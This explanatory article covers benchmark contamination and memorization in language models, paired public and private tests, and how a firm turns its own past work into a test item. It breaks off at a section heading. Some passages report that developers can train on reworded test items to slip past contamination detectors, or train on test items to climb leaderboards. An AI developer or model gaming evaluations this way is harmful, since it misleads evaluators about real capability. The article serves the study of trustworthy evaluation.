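# Using private institutional material to build AI evaluations that models cannot have memorized

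## What is an evaluation built from private institutional material?

OpenAI keeps a set of 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It tests whether new models can find and fix the bugs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety document OpenAI released with the model in September 2026, reports that the model scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41.

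A test like this is an institutional evaluation. Its tasks come from institutional material, meaning the non-public code, documents, records and work products of one organization. OpenAI says it wanted the suite that includes the 41 bugs to have end-to-end tasks close to actual research work. Bugs that never left a company's own systems should also avoid a problem with public tests. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a high score on a public test may partly reflect exposure to the test itself.

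### Benchmarks, training data and cutoffs

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the results into a total. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

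Much of the argument about contamination has been about SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Each task is based on a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. Hidden tests then check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for defects, and AI developers came to routinely report scores on it when they released models.

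A model gets its abilities from training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, which uses the most computing power, the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then refines its behaviour, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a more selective set of examples. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Training data includes more than web pages. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists public internet text, "public and private datasets" and text generated by other models among the sources for a model it released in September 2026.

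A model's training cutoff is the developer's stated end date for its training data. A test written after that date should be absent from the data if the date is accurate and the model has not since been updated with newer data. Outsiders have to take the developer's word for the date, and there can be more than one. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two for each model, one for the training data as a whole and one for the period its knowledge reliably covers. For one model, these are January 2026 and August 2025.

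### Contamination and memorization

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. With a language model, the examiner usually cannot find out what was in the training data. Most developers do not track or disclose contamination, according to Bengio and colleagues. Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 documents (developers' system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluation reports). About a fifth mentioned keeping test items out of training, and about 5% fully stated how the evaluators had done it. These figures are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

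A model has memorized a test item when it answers from a stored trace of having seen the item instead of working the answer out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) demonstrates this. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach, while another model judged how much task-specific detail they revealed. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce such details for some tasks.

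This is strong evidence that the models had stored some of the items. It is weaker evidence about scores, because OpenAI published examples but not how many of the 500 tasks the models could recite. Contamination can also help a model that cannot recite the tasks. OpenAI points out that students who have seen an exam in advance will do better even if they have not memorized the answers.

### How a public test gets into training data

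The simplest way for a benchmark to enter training data is as a direct copy. Benchmark developers post their questions and answers online, and the programs that collect web pages for training pick them up. Removing the original is not enough. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets.

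Paraphrases and translations are harder to catch. Developers often screen training data for runs of words that match a test, and a reworded question passes through. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, then one of the strongest available. The multilingual benchmarks XNLI and MLQA are translations of an English original, and Rajore, Chandran and colleagues note in *TRUCE* (2024) that a model that has seen the English version may recover the answers in another language even if its training data never included the translation.

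People also write about test questions in blog posts and teaching materials, and their worked solutions keep the structure of the problem even where the wording is new. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) list these write-ups alongside fine-tuning data that resembles the test, such as large collections of questions and answers in a benchmark's own format. They also mention developers who deliberately include test items in training data to climb a leaderboard.

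Contamination is harder to define for fine-tuning data. Training on a reworded test item is contamination, but training on a thousand new exercises in the same style may be ordinary practice. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes levels of contamination, from exact copies and paraphrases to exposure to a solution template or to repeated public discussion, each of which may affect scores differently. Withholding a test works well against copies, paraphrases, translations and write-ups, which all require a published original, but much less well against training on similar exercises.

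### Four kinds of test

Test builders have responded by hiding different things from different people.

| Kind of test | Example | What is hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | SWE-bench Verified | Nothing, after publication | Nobody |
| Private test set | The US standards agency NIST's 2026 program | Questions and answers | The public and model developers, although developers' servers may receive the questions during testing |
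| Dynamic test | Chatbot Arena, which uses prompts that visitors type in | Items that do not exist yet or are not yet in use | Everyone, until the item appears |
| Institutional evaluation | OpenAI's 41 research bugs | Questions, answers and the files behind them | Everyone outside the organization |

Institutional evaluations differ from the other kinds in where their tasks come from, but the kinds overlap. An organization can make its institutional evaluation dynamic as well by continually replacing the tasks, and most institutional evaluations are also private test sets in the sense that nobody publishes the items.

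NIST's AITE program uses the simplest form of private test set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes datasets in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video that developers cannot access. Other kinds of testing have long used the same idea. The College Board keeps its current SAT questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and validation studies. Truong and colleagues describe this as keeping the content private and the design public. They add that secrecy is harder to maintain with a language model than with a student, because each use of a commercial model sends it the full question.

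Who sees a private question depends on where the model runs. Rajore and colleagues describe several cases. If the model is available only through its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and the test owner has to trust it not to train on them, so the test is only semi-private. If the developer has released the model for download, the test owner can run it in-house without sharing the questions. A third party that both sides trust can also hold both the model and the test.

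OpenAI's bugs are an awkward case for the last row of the table because OpenAI both owns the material and trains the model. Outsiders can't see the test, but whether the bugs stayed out of training depends on how OpenAI separates its own files. When a bank or hospital tests a model it bought from another company, the developer normally has no copy of the records.

### Two meanings of "private"

People may call a test private because its questions are unseen or because the facts needed to answer them are unseen, and the difference matters a good deal.

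A mathematician may write a new problem and show it to nobody, but the definitions, theorems and standard techniques that solve it are in textbooks, and a model has very likely trained on them. This is mostly fine for mathematics, because the test is supposed to measure what someone can do with known tools. It is a bigger problem where the facts more or less are the answer. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test with questions written from published case reports. No question leaked, but a model can succeed by recalling the reports. They call this "derivative" contamination and argue that such a test is contaminated from the moment it is created. Under the narrower definition given above, the test is clean because no test item is in the training data, but its score has much the same weakness as the score of a contaminated test.

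In one real case, a SWE-bench task could be passed only by adding a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that Django, the software project concerned, had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1. That information was in Django's public release notes, so hiding the benchmark question would not have helped.

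An institutional evaluation usually has both properties. Nobody outside OpenAI has read the question "why did this experiment fail?" or the experiment's code, so the model has to get the relevant facts from the files it receives during the test. There are exceptions because institutional material is rarely entirely private. Company code calls public software libraries, and a hospital's notes draw on published medicine.

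Tests with both properties can also come from sources other than institutions. SRE-Bench, which also appears in OpenAI's system card, tests whether models can work out what compiled software does without access to its source code. Its 262 test files come from 19 privately developed programs, so there is no public source code for a model to have memorized.

### The claim and its links

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research India, observed that companies already tested models on internal benchmarks, some built from user data, and did not share them for reasons of privacy and commercial advantage. They introduced the term "private benchmarking" for testing a model without showing its developer the test, and revealing only the results. They also built a system that can do this with secure hardware or cryptography. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench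 Verified scores and asked industry and academia to invest in "privately authored" benchmarks. A session at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, then proposed shared standards for tests that are never released. Its organizers wrote that contamination "becomes impossible by design" if a model has never seen the benchmark.

Spelled out for institutional material, the reasoning has four steps:

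1. The material was never public.
2. So the model never trained on it.
3. So the model cannot have memorized it.
4. So its score shows genuine capability.

Every step can fail. An organization may be mistaken about what is public, for example because an employee pasted in open-source code years ago. Material that was never public may still have reached a training set, since developers use private datasets as well as web pages, and some of them test models on their own work. Even if a model never trained on the organization's code, it may have trained on the same bug, with its fix, in someone else's software.

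Secrecy gives the least support to the most important inference, from "not memorized" to "capable." Angulo and colleagues list five ways answer information can reach a model: the test item, the documents behind it, news of how a question turned out, long familiarity with that type of problem, and finding the answer during the test. They conclude that keeping a test private blocks only the first. If the underlying documents and outcomes are also private, an institutional evaluation should block the second and third, but a model could still draw on its familiarity with the problem type or find the answer during the test.

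The tasks can also be faulty. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, partly because contamination seemed rarer there. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation by July 2026.

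## How much lower do models score on questions they cannot have seen?

In the main comparisons so far, models score zero to about ten percentage points lower on private questions than on similar public ones. Memorization may explain only part of that drop, because the private questions can be harder.

### How much contamination can add to a score

Suppose a model saw a share *c* of a test's items during training, and seeing an item raises the model's accuracy on it from *p* to *q*. The model's score is then (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq* instead of *p*, so contamination inflates the score by *c*(*q* − *p*). For example, if the model saw 30% of the items, and seeing an item raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 50% to 62%.

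Strong models have less to gain from having seen the questions. A model that already solves 95% of the items gains at most 1.5 points from having seen 30% of them, because q, its accuracy on the seen items, cannot exceed 100%.

The formula assumes, sometimes wrongly, that seeing some items does not help with the others. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on general instructions plus half of a benchmark's test items, repeated five times, and compared it with a copy trained only on the general instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 91.7% on the seen half and barely changed on the unseen half. The formula predicts an inflation of 23.5 points for the whole test, and the actual inflation was 24.4.

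The formula did much worse on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It predicts 17.5 points of inflation, but the overall score was inflated by 25.2 points, because accuracy rose on the unseen half (from 24.2% to 39.6%) as well as on the seen half (from 25.3% to 60.3%). The model had presumably learned something about how to solve such problems, or at least how to set out the answers. Developers sometimes deal with contamination by reporting only the score on the clean items, but on a test like GSM8K that score may be inflated too.

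### Putting a test into the training data on purpose

Outsiders do not know c or q for commercial models. Researchers can measure the effect of exposure in their own models by training one on the test and comparing it with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set. That test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and a model has to write out a solution instead of picking an option. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each combination of size and number of copies had its own model. This gives tight experimental control but is expensive, which is why the models are so small.

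Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test set did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) long and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up a large share of its training data, about 2%.

The models had not learned any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed either the wording or the numbers of the problems, but not both, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less at every dose they report.

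Far fewer copies of the test could lower a model's loss without raising its score. Loss is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. The researchers fitted a curve, L = E + k·C^(−α), where L is loss, C is the computing power spent on training and E is the floor that loss approaches as C grows. They estimated the floor at 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. A single copy took almost every model's loss below 3.594, which no amount of clean training would do if the curve holds. This is one reason that a model's ability to recite some of a benchmark's tasks does not prove that its score is inflated.

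Several things weakened the effect of contamination:

- **More training on other text.** Extra fresh data lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, because the test made up a smaller share of what they had trained on.
- **Fine-tuning on similar problems.** Training on MATH's separate practice set helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test. It hurt models that had seen more, apparently because they forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems.
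- **Randomness in the output.** A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low doses and cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high doses.
- **Longer solutions.** With 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

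The last two results both occur because one wrong token can throw a recitation off course. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In practice, the risk of an error at each token declines as the recitation goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues model the loss at token t as E + A·t^(−α). If E is above zero, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the risks add up to a finite total, and the model can recite solutions of any length. This second case occurred only with heavy contamination.

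The exact thresholds probably do not carry over to commercial models, which are vastly larger, because larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies. None of the models tested could solve the problems without help, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model can both reason and recall.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which already had some real ability, on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Five passes through those questions raised its average success rate on the whole test from about 22% to about 54%. A few hundred questions were enough here, perhaps because fine-tuning comes last and no later training dilutes it.

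### Detecting contamination from outside

Outsiders can only estimate c for a commercial model from indirect signs, and the estimates vary widely. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for a sample of 513 MMLU questions and counted 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained much of the question's wording and the exact text of the correct answer. They also gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same questions with either a wrong answer option or a word of the question blanked out, and asked for the missing text. This method flagged 72.5% of questions on average. With p at 50% and q at 90%, the first rate implies an inflation of 5.5 points and the second 29 points.

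Neither rate is a good estimate of c. The search tool does not cover everything that models train on. The blanking method probably overcounts, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Reddy M and Karmakar compare their results with the chance rate for picking words at random, which is close to zero.

A better comparison would use similar text from outside the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a new programming test, cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that did this for SWE-bench and found that models reproduced the benchmark's reference fixes far more often than they reproduced similar code from elsewhere.

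Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions. The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described the key terms indirectly. This is more direct evidence that wording matters, but some of the new versions may be harder or faulty, and GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The audit attributes this to an unusual kind of memorization, but a fault in how the researchers collected its answers seems at least as likely. The researchers also estimated that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

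A developer can hide contamination fairly easily. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the test items before they fine-tuned Phi-2 on them. With five repetitions, accuracy on those items still rose by 15 points on average. They then tried four published detection methods, each set to wrongly flag 1% of clean items. The best method flagged 21% of the items when Phi-2 had trained on the original wording five times. When it had trained on the reworded items, no method flagged more than 1.6%, which is hardly better than chance.

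Access to the training data helps detect leaked test items, but checks still miss many that have been reworded. A search for matching runs of eight words found under 1% of the more heavily reworded items, and a check that used a language model found between 12% and 50%, depending on the benchmark. A cheating developer could run the same check, drop the items it caught and train on the rest, which still added 8 points. These are 2024 methods tested on a small model, but even when nobody tried to hide the items, the best of the four methods caught only 7% of those that had appeared once in the training data.

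### What a developer can check

Developers can check for memorization by searching their own training data and comparing a model's answers with the reference solutions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, describes such a comparison on three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compared each fix with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized it. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flagged copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the problem as possibly memorized.

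At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, the lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on a multilingual version. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement. That seems right for the lead, since the result held across the full range of thresholds. The conclusion is weaker for the scores themselves, because a filter based on code similarity will miss solutions in which the model has memorized the idea of a fix but written it differently.

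In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly. It had evidently memorized the fix but may well have passed without it, in which case q − p is zero for that item. Memorization may also not have raised scores on CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. Anthropic found most of CharXiv's question-and-answer pairs in the training data, yet Mythos Preview scored higher on rewritten versions of 100 questions than on the originals.

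Anthropic also used a closed-book probe, which means asking a model the test questions without the supporting files or tools. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with web access and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. Some of those closed-book answers came from long chains of deduction, so Anthropic looked at the short ones, of which 15.1% were correct, and suggests that figure as a better upper limit on memorization. Anthropic also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, an image-based test, in its training data. It could not work out how much they had helped, and left the score out.

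### Paired tests

A paired test does not require finding c. The evaluator gives the same models two sets of similar items, one public and one private, and compares the scores.

The best-known example is from 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote them all without help from language models. The team at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, took care to match the difficulty of the two sets:

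- The writers aimed for the same spread of solution steps as in GSM8K, and the team dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.
- Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 of the new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, because models of that generation failed nearly all such problems.

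Models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization, though the relationship was loose. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so even a model with a large drop could do arithmetic.

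The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough not to need memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula also supports this explanation, since the inflation shrinks as p approaches 100%.

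*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a reasoning test from Meta, is an example of a paired test with no contamination. Experts wrote 820 problems for it, and the researchers have since published 615 and kept 205 private. All 820 were still private when the researchers tested the models, so any difference in scores between the two sets came from something other than exposure.

Patel and colleagues compare estimated abilities rather than raw percentages. They fit an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each item, so that the log-odds of the model's score on the item are about a(θ − b), plus an adjustment for the grader's leniency. Here *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Across 47 configurations (models at different reasoning settings), the abilities estimated from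 the public items and those estimated from the private items had a correlation of about 0.97. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.13 logits, on a leaderboard that spans roughly 3 logits.

This is good evidence that the two sets are well matched. Noise alone can still produce large differences, since about one configuration in twenty differed by 0.45 logits or more without having seen any of the questions. Patel and colleagues plan to flag any future model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error. If their published margins scale with the number of items in the usual way, that threshold is about 0.12 logits, which would flag around half of the clean models they tested.

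### Private company code and government tests

SWE-bench Pro is the closest of these paired tests to institutional material. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, also at Scale AI, collected 1,865 programming tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |
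| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing yet; reserved for checks on overfitting |

For the public set, Deng and colleagues chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code, but a licence is only a legal deterrent, and Anthropic's filter found some signs of memorization in this set too.

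When the benchmark came out, Scale Labs, the company's research arm, reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. With 276 commercial tasks, the margin of error on each drop is about 5 points, so the 4.9-point drop for Opus 4.1 could be due to chance. Scale has interpreted the gap in two ways. Scale Labs presents it as a more realistic measure of how well models generalize to unseen code, while Deng and colleagues say it shows how hard enterprise codebases are to navigate.

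The paper's own scores for GPT-5, 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial one, seem to show a far larger gap, but they probably come from different setups. The public scores for Claude models nearly match those on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, where models had no cost limit and up to 250 turns. The commercial scores for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 match the launch figures, when the public scores were much lower. A more generous setup, possibly including more time to reason, seems to have raised GPT-5's public score by more than the original gap between the two sets. Hanks's August 2026 guide, *SWE-bench Pro*, likewise attributes part of a roughly threefold rise in leaderboard scores to causes other than better models.

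The most recent pair of scores comes from Morph, which sells coding tools and tracks Scale's leaderboards. In October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. Several of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were on neither. Morph also lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that figure comes from a collection of developers' own results, so comparing it with a commercial score from Scale's setup would be misleading.

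The US government also uses non-public tests. In 2026, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had fixed in advance. CAISI described two of them as held out and uncontaminated: PortBench, a software-engineering test it had built, and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. In DeepSeek's own report, the model was competitive with leading US models. CAISI found that it did worse on several benchmarks missing from that report, including both held-out ones, and estimated that it was about eight months behind overall.

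CAISI found a similar pattern for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI built. CAISI's preliminary evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also mixed public and private benchmarks.

Contamination could explain these results, but so could other things. A developer may choose to report the benchmarks its model does best on. The public and private tests also measure different abilities. And DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cybersecurity test that CAISI does not count among its two uncontaminated benchmarks, so that gap needs some other explanation.

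### Correcting for difficulty

The raw gap between public and private scores reflects memorization and every other difference between the two sets. The private items may be harder, use less common programming languages or contain more faulty tasks. Faulty tasks can also exaggerate the effect of memorization, because a model can hardly pass a task with a hidden requirement unless it has seen the answer. Grading errors can also affect scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program had marked about 30% of MATH's reference solutions as wrong.

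One way to allow for differences in difficulty is to test a reference model that has seen neither set. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public items and 70% on the private ones, while the reference model scores 60% and 55%. The reference model cannot have memorized either set, so its 5-point drop must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting that from the first model's 10-point drop leaves about 5 points unexplained.

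This is valid only if the harder items would cost both models the same number of points in the absence of contamination. For models of different strength, that is a big assumption, and other reasonable ones give different answers:

| Assumed effect of the harder items on both models | Expected private score | Unexplained drop |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points | 75% | 5 points |
| Same proportion of the score | 73.3% | 3.3 points |
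| Same change in log-odds | 76.5% | 6.5 points |

Sampling error can easily exceed a remainder of this size. With 500 items in each set, the margin of error on the 5-point estimate is about 8 points in either direction if the four scores vary independently. It is usually somewhat smaller because both models answer the same items.

The reference also must not have seen any of the public items, and should preferably be about as capable as the model under test. If it has seen some, part of its own drop comes from memorization, and the correction removes too much. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that comparable clean models are often unavailable. For an old benchmark, every competitive model is newer than the test, and the models that predate it may be too weak to show a difference in difficulty. People can serve as the reference instead, as they did for GSM1k, though 14 people solving about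 four problems each is a small sample.

SWE-bench Pro offers a partial reference. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out before the benchmark, so they cannot have trained on its published tasks, though they may have trained on the open-source code behind them. Muse Spark 1.1 came out later and could have seen the tasks. Its drop on the commercial tasks falls between the earlier models' drops when measured in log-odds, though in percentage points its drop of 10 looks suspicious next to theirs of 4.9 and 8.2. If the commercial tasks had reduced its log-odds as much as they reduced the earlier models', it would have scored between 48% and 54% on them, and it scored 51.5%.

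So these scores show no clear sign that a year of public exposure inflated the results. The comparison is rough because Scale's setup changed in the meantime. It also cannot detect an advantage that all three models share from training on the open-source projects themselves.

### What equal averages can hide

A model can have the same average score on the public and private sets even if it has memorized part of the public one. Suppose it has memorized 20% of the public items and solves 62.5% of the rest, for a public score of 70%. If the private items are slightly easier and it solves 70% of them, the gap is zero.

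Hou and colleagues found that two models can have similar average scores but differ widely on individual questions. They took their contaminated Llama-2 model and applied a published technique that tries to suppress memorized answers as the model writes. Its average success rate was then within about 2 points of the clean model's, but on individual questions the two models' success rates differed by an average of 19 points. The treated model still did too well on some questions and now did too badly on others, and these errors almost cancelled out in the average. Chance explains little of the difference, since two batches of 50 answers per question from the same clean model differed by only about 4 points.

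The private items in a paired test usually differ from the public ones, so evaluators cannot match them one to one. They can still look for public items on which a model does better than its general ability would predict. Anthropic may have found some in SWE-bench. When it added back the problems its filter had flagged, the pass rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fell, which suggests that those problems were harder than average, but Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, though its overall lead hardly depended on them.

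## How is an organization's own work turned into a test?

An organization takes a completed job, restores the files to how they were before the job began, and gives a model the same request. Most of the effort goes into keeping the answer out of those files and deciding what counts as a good answer.

The steps below use an invented example. A firm of 300 people rents out construction equipment and bills by the day. On 16 April, a customer moved from a £40-a-day plan to a £55-a-day plan. The correct bill for April was 15 days at each rate, or £1,425, but the billing program charged the 16th at both rates and billed £1,465. The customer complained, and a support worker opened a ticket. An engineer found that the program applied the old rate through the 16th and changed it to end that rate on the 15th. The firm adopted the fix and closed the ticket.

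### Choosing the work

Work can only be turned into a test if its outcome is known. For the billing error, later invoices show that the fix worked. A decision to raise prices would be much harder to use, since nobody knows what would have happened if prices had stayed the same.

Published projects filter heavily. For *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) started with bugs that had been fixed in Google's internal tracker and required each to match exactly one code change. They dropped reports with screenshots, fixes of 150 lines or more, and bugs without a reliable test, which left 178 bugs. For *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) at Meta used developers' real requests to an AI coding assistant, each linked to the code change the company then adopted. They left out changes that came from several conversations, because no single request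 described the whole job.

The builder then looks through release notes, status pages, conference talks and the outside tools that staff used, to check that nobody published the material or the result, or sent either to a model company. Suppose the billing firm began with three bugs. It drops one because its status page explained the cause, and another because an engineer pasted the code into a chatbot. The chatbot's provider may have promised not to train on business data, but the firm would be relying on that promise.

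Several published projects would fail a strict version of this check. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how an employee of the research group tried AI agents on three of his own tasks. Epoch had already published two of the results, a web page and an article, and the agent rebuilding the web page was given the original. This was reasonable for testing whether AI could do his job, but it does not rule out memorization. Jha and colleagues describe Meta's code as unseen by models, yet each of their tasks comes from a session in which a model read the request and wrote code. Whether those requests or that code could reach a training set depends on who ran the model and on what terms.

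Vendors also sell or promote such tests. In *CompanyBench*, Ma, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe tasks built from five years of one financial-technology firm's tickets, messages and databases, and say that none of the data was ever public. They work for Turing, which supplies datasets to AI developers, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. A buyer would also want to know whether any developer had privately received any of these records.

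### Freezing the files and removing the answer

The simplest way to freeze the files is to copy everything as it stood on a date before the work started. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) does this for two open-source projects and turns changes made after the snapshot into tasks. The billing firm copies its repository (its code and the code's history), the ticket as the support worker first wrote it, and the customer database from the same day.

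Old code does not always run. Jha and colleagues explain that Meta's code search covers only recent versions and some of its programming tools expire after 30 to 365 days. They therefore undo the adopted change in today's code and leave everything else unchanged. As the code develops, more of the old changes become impossible to undo cleanly, so Meta has to keep rebuilding the test from newer work.

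Undoing one change can also leave clues. Suppose the billing firm found the same mistake in its credit notes in June and fixed that too. If it undid only the April change, the model could still copy the corrected credit-note code.

The people building the test need the code's later history to confirm that the bug was real and already present. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, lets an automated auditor consult later versions of the code for this purpose. The auditor must base its decision on the code change itself and may not cite the programmer's description of the fix.

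The model should not see any record that reveals the answer. In the billing example, the answer appears in the engineer's note on the code change ("stop charging the switch day twice"), in later comments on the ticket, in chat messages and in a test that the engineer added with the fix. The firm cuts the history off at the freeze date, searches what remains for words that could reveal the answer, and has someone read it through.

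Meta could not cut off access as completely, because its agents (models that use tools over many steps) need the company's version-control system to work normally. Jha and colleagues removed requests that gave the ID number of the change containing the solution, since an agent could look it up. An agent might still find a solution by searching the history for the right words.

### Clearing personal data and client secrets

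The billing firm's contract with its customer may forbid it from sharing the terms, and data-protection law may cover the people named in the ticket. So the firm's lawyers must approve before it sends the files to the developer of the model under test, or to any other company whose model grades the answers. If they refuse, the firm can test a downloadable model on its own machines or leave the item out.

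*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes PACE-Bench, a set of 43 programming tasks built from internal development records at Alibaba. The records contained no customer data, the company had told developers that it recorded their sessions to improve its engineering, and the researchers removed personal identifiers before analyzing the records.

Redaction can remove facts that the model needs. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house language model and mentions masking numbers, identifiers and long strings while turning internal requests into templates. Masking the billing ticket this way would hide the dates, the two daily rates and the £40 overcharge, leaving the model nothing to solve.

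Consistent replacement works better. The firm can give the customer the same false name in the ticket, the database and the code, and multiply every price by the same factor. Dates are harder to change, because moving them all forward by 20 days would put the plan change in May, which has 31 days, and alter the correct bill. The firm therefore keeps the real dates. But its lawyers insist on removing the customer's contract, which causes trouble later.

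### Writing the instruction and setting the conditions

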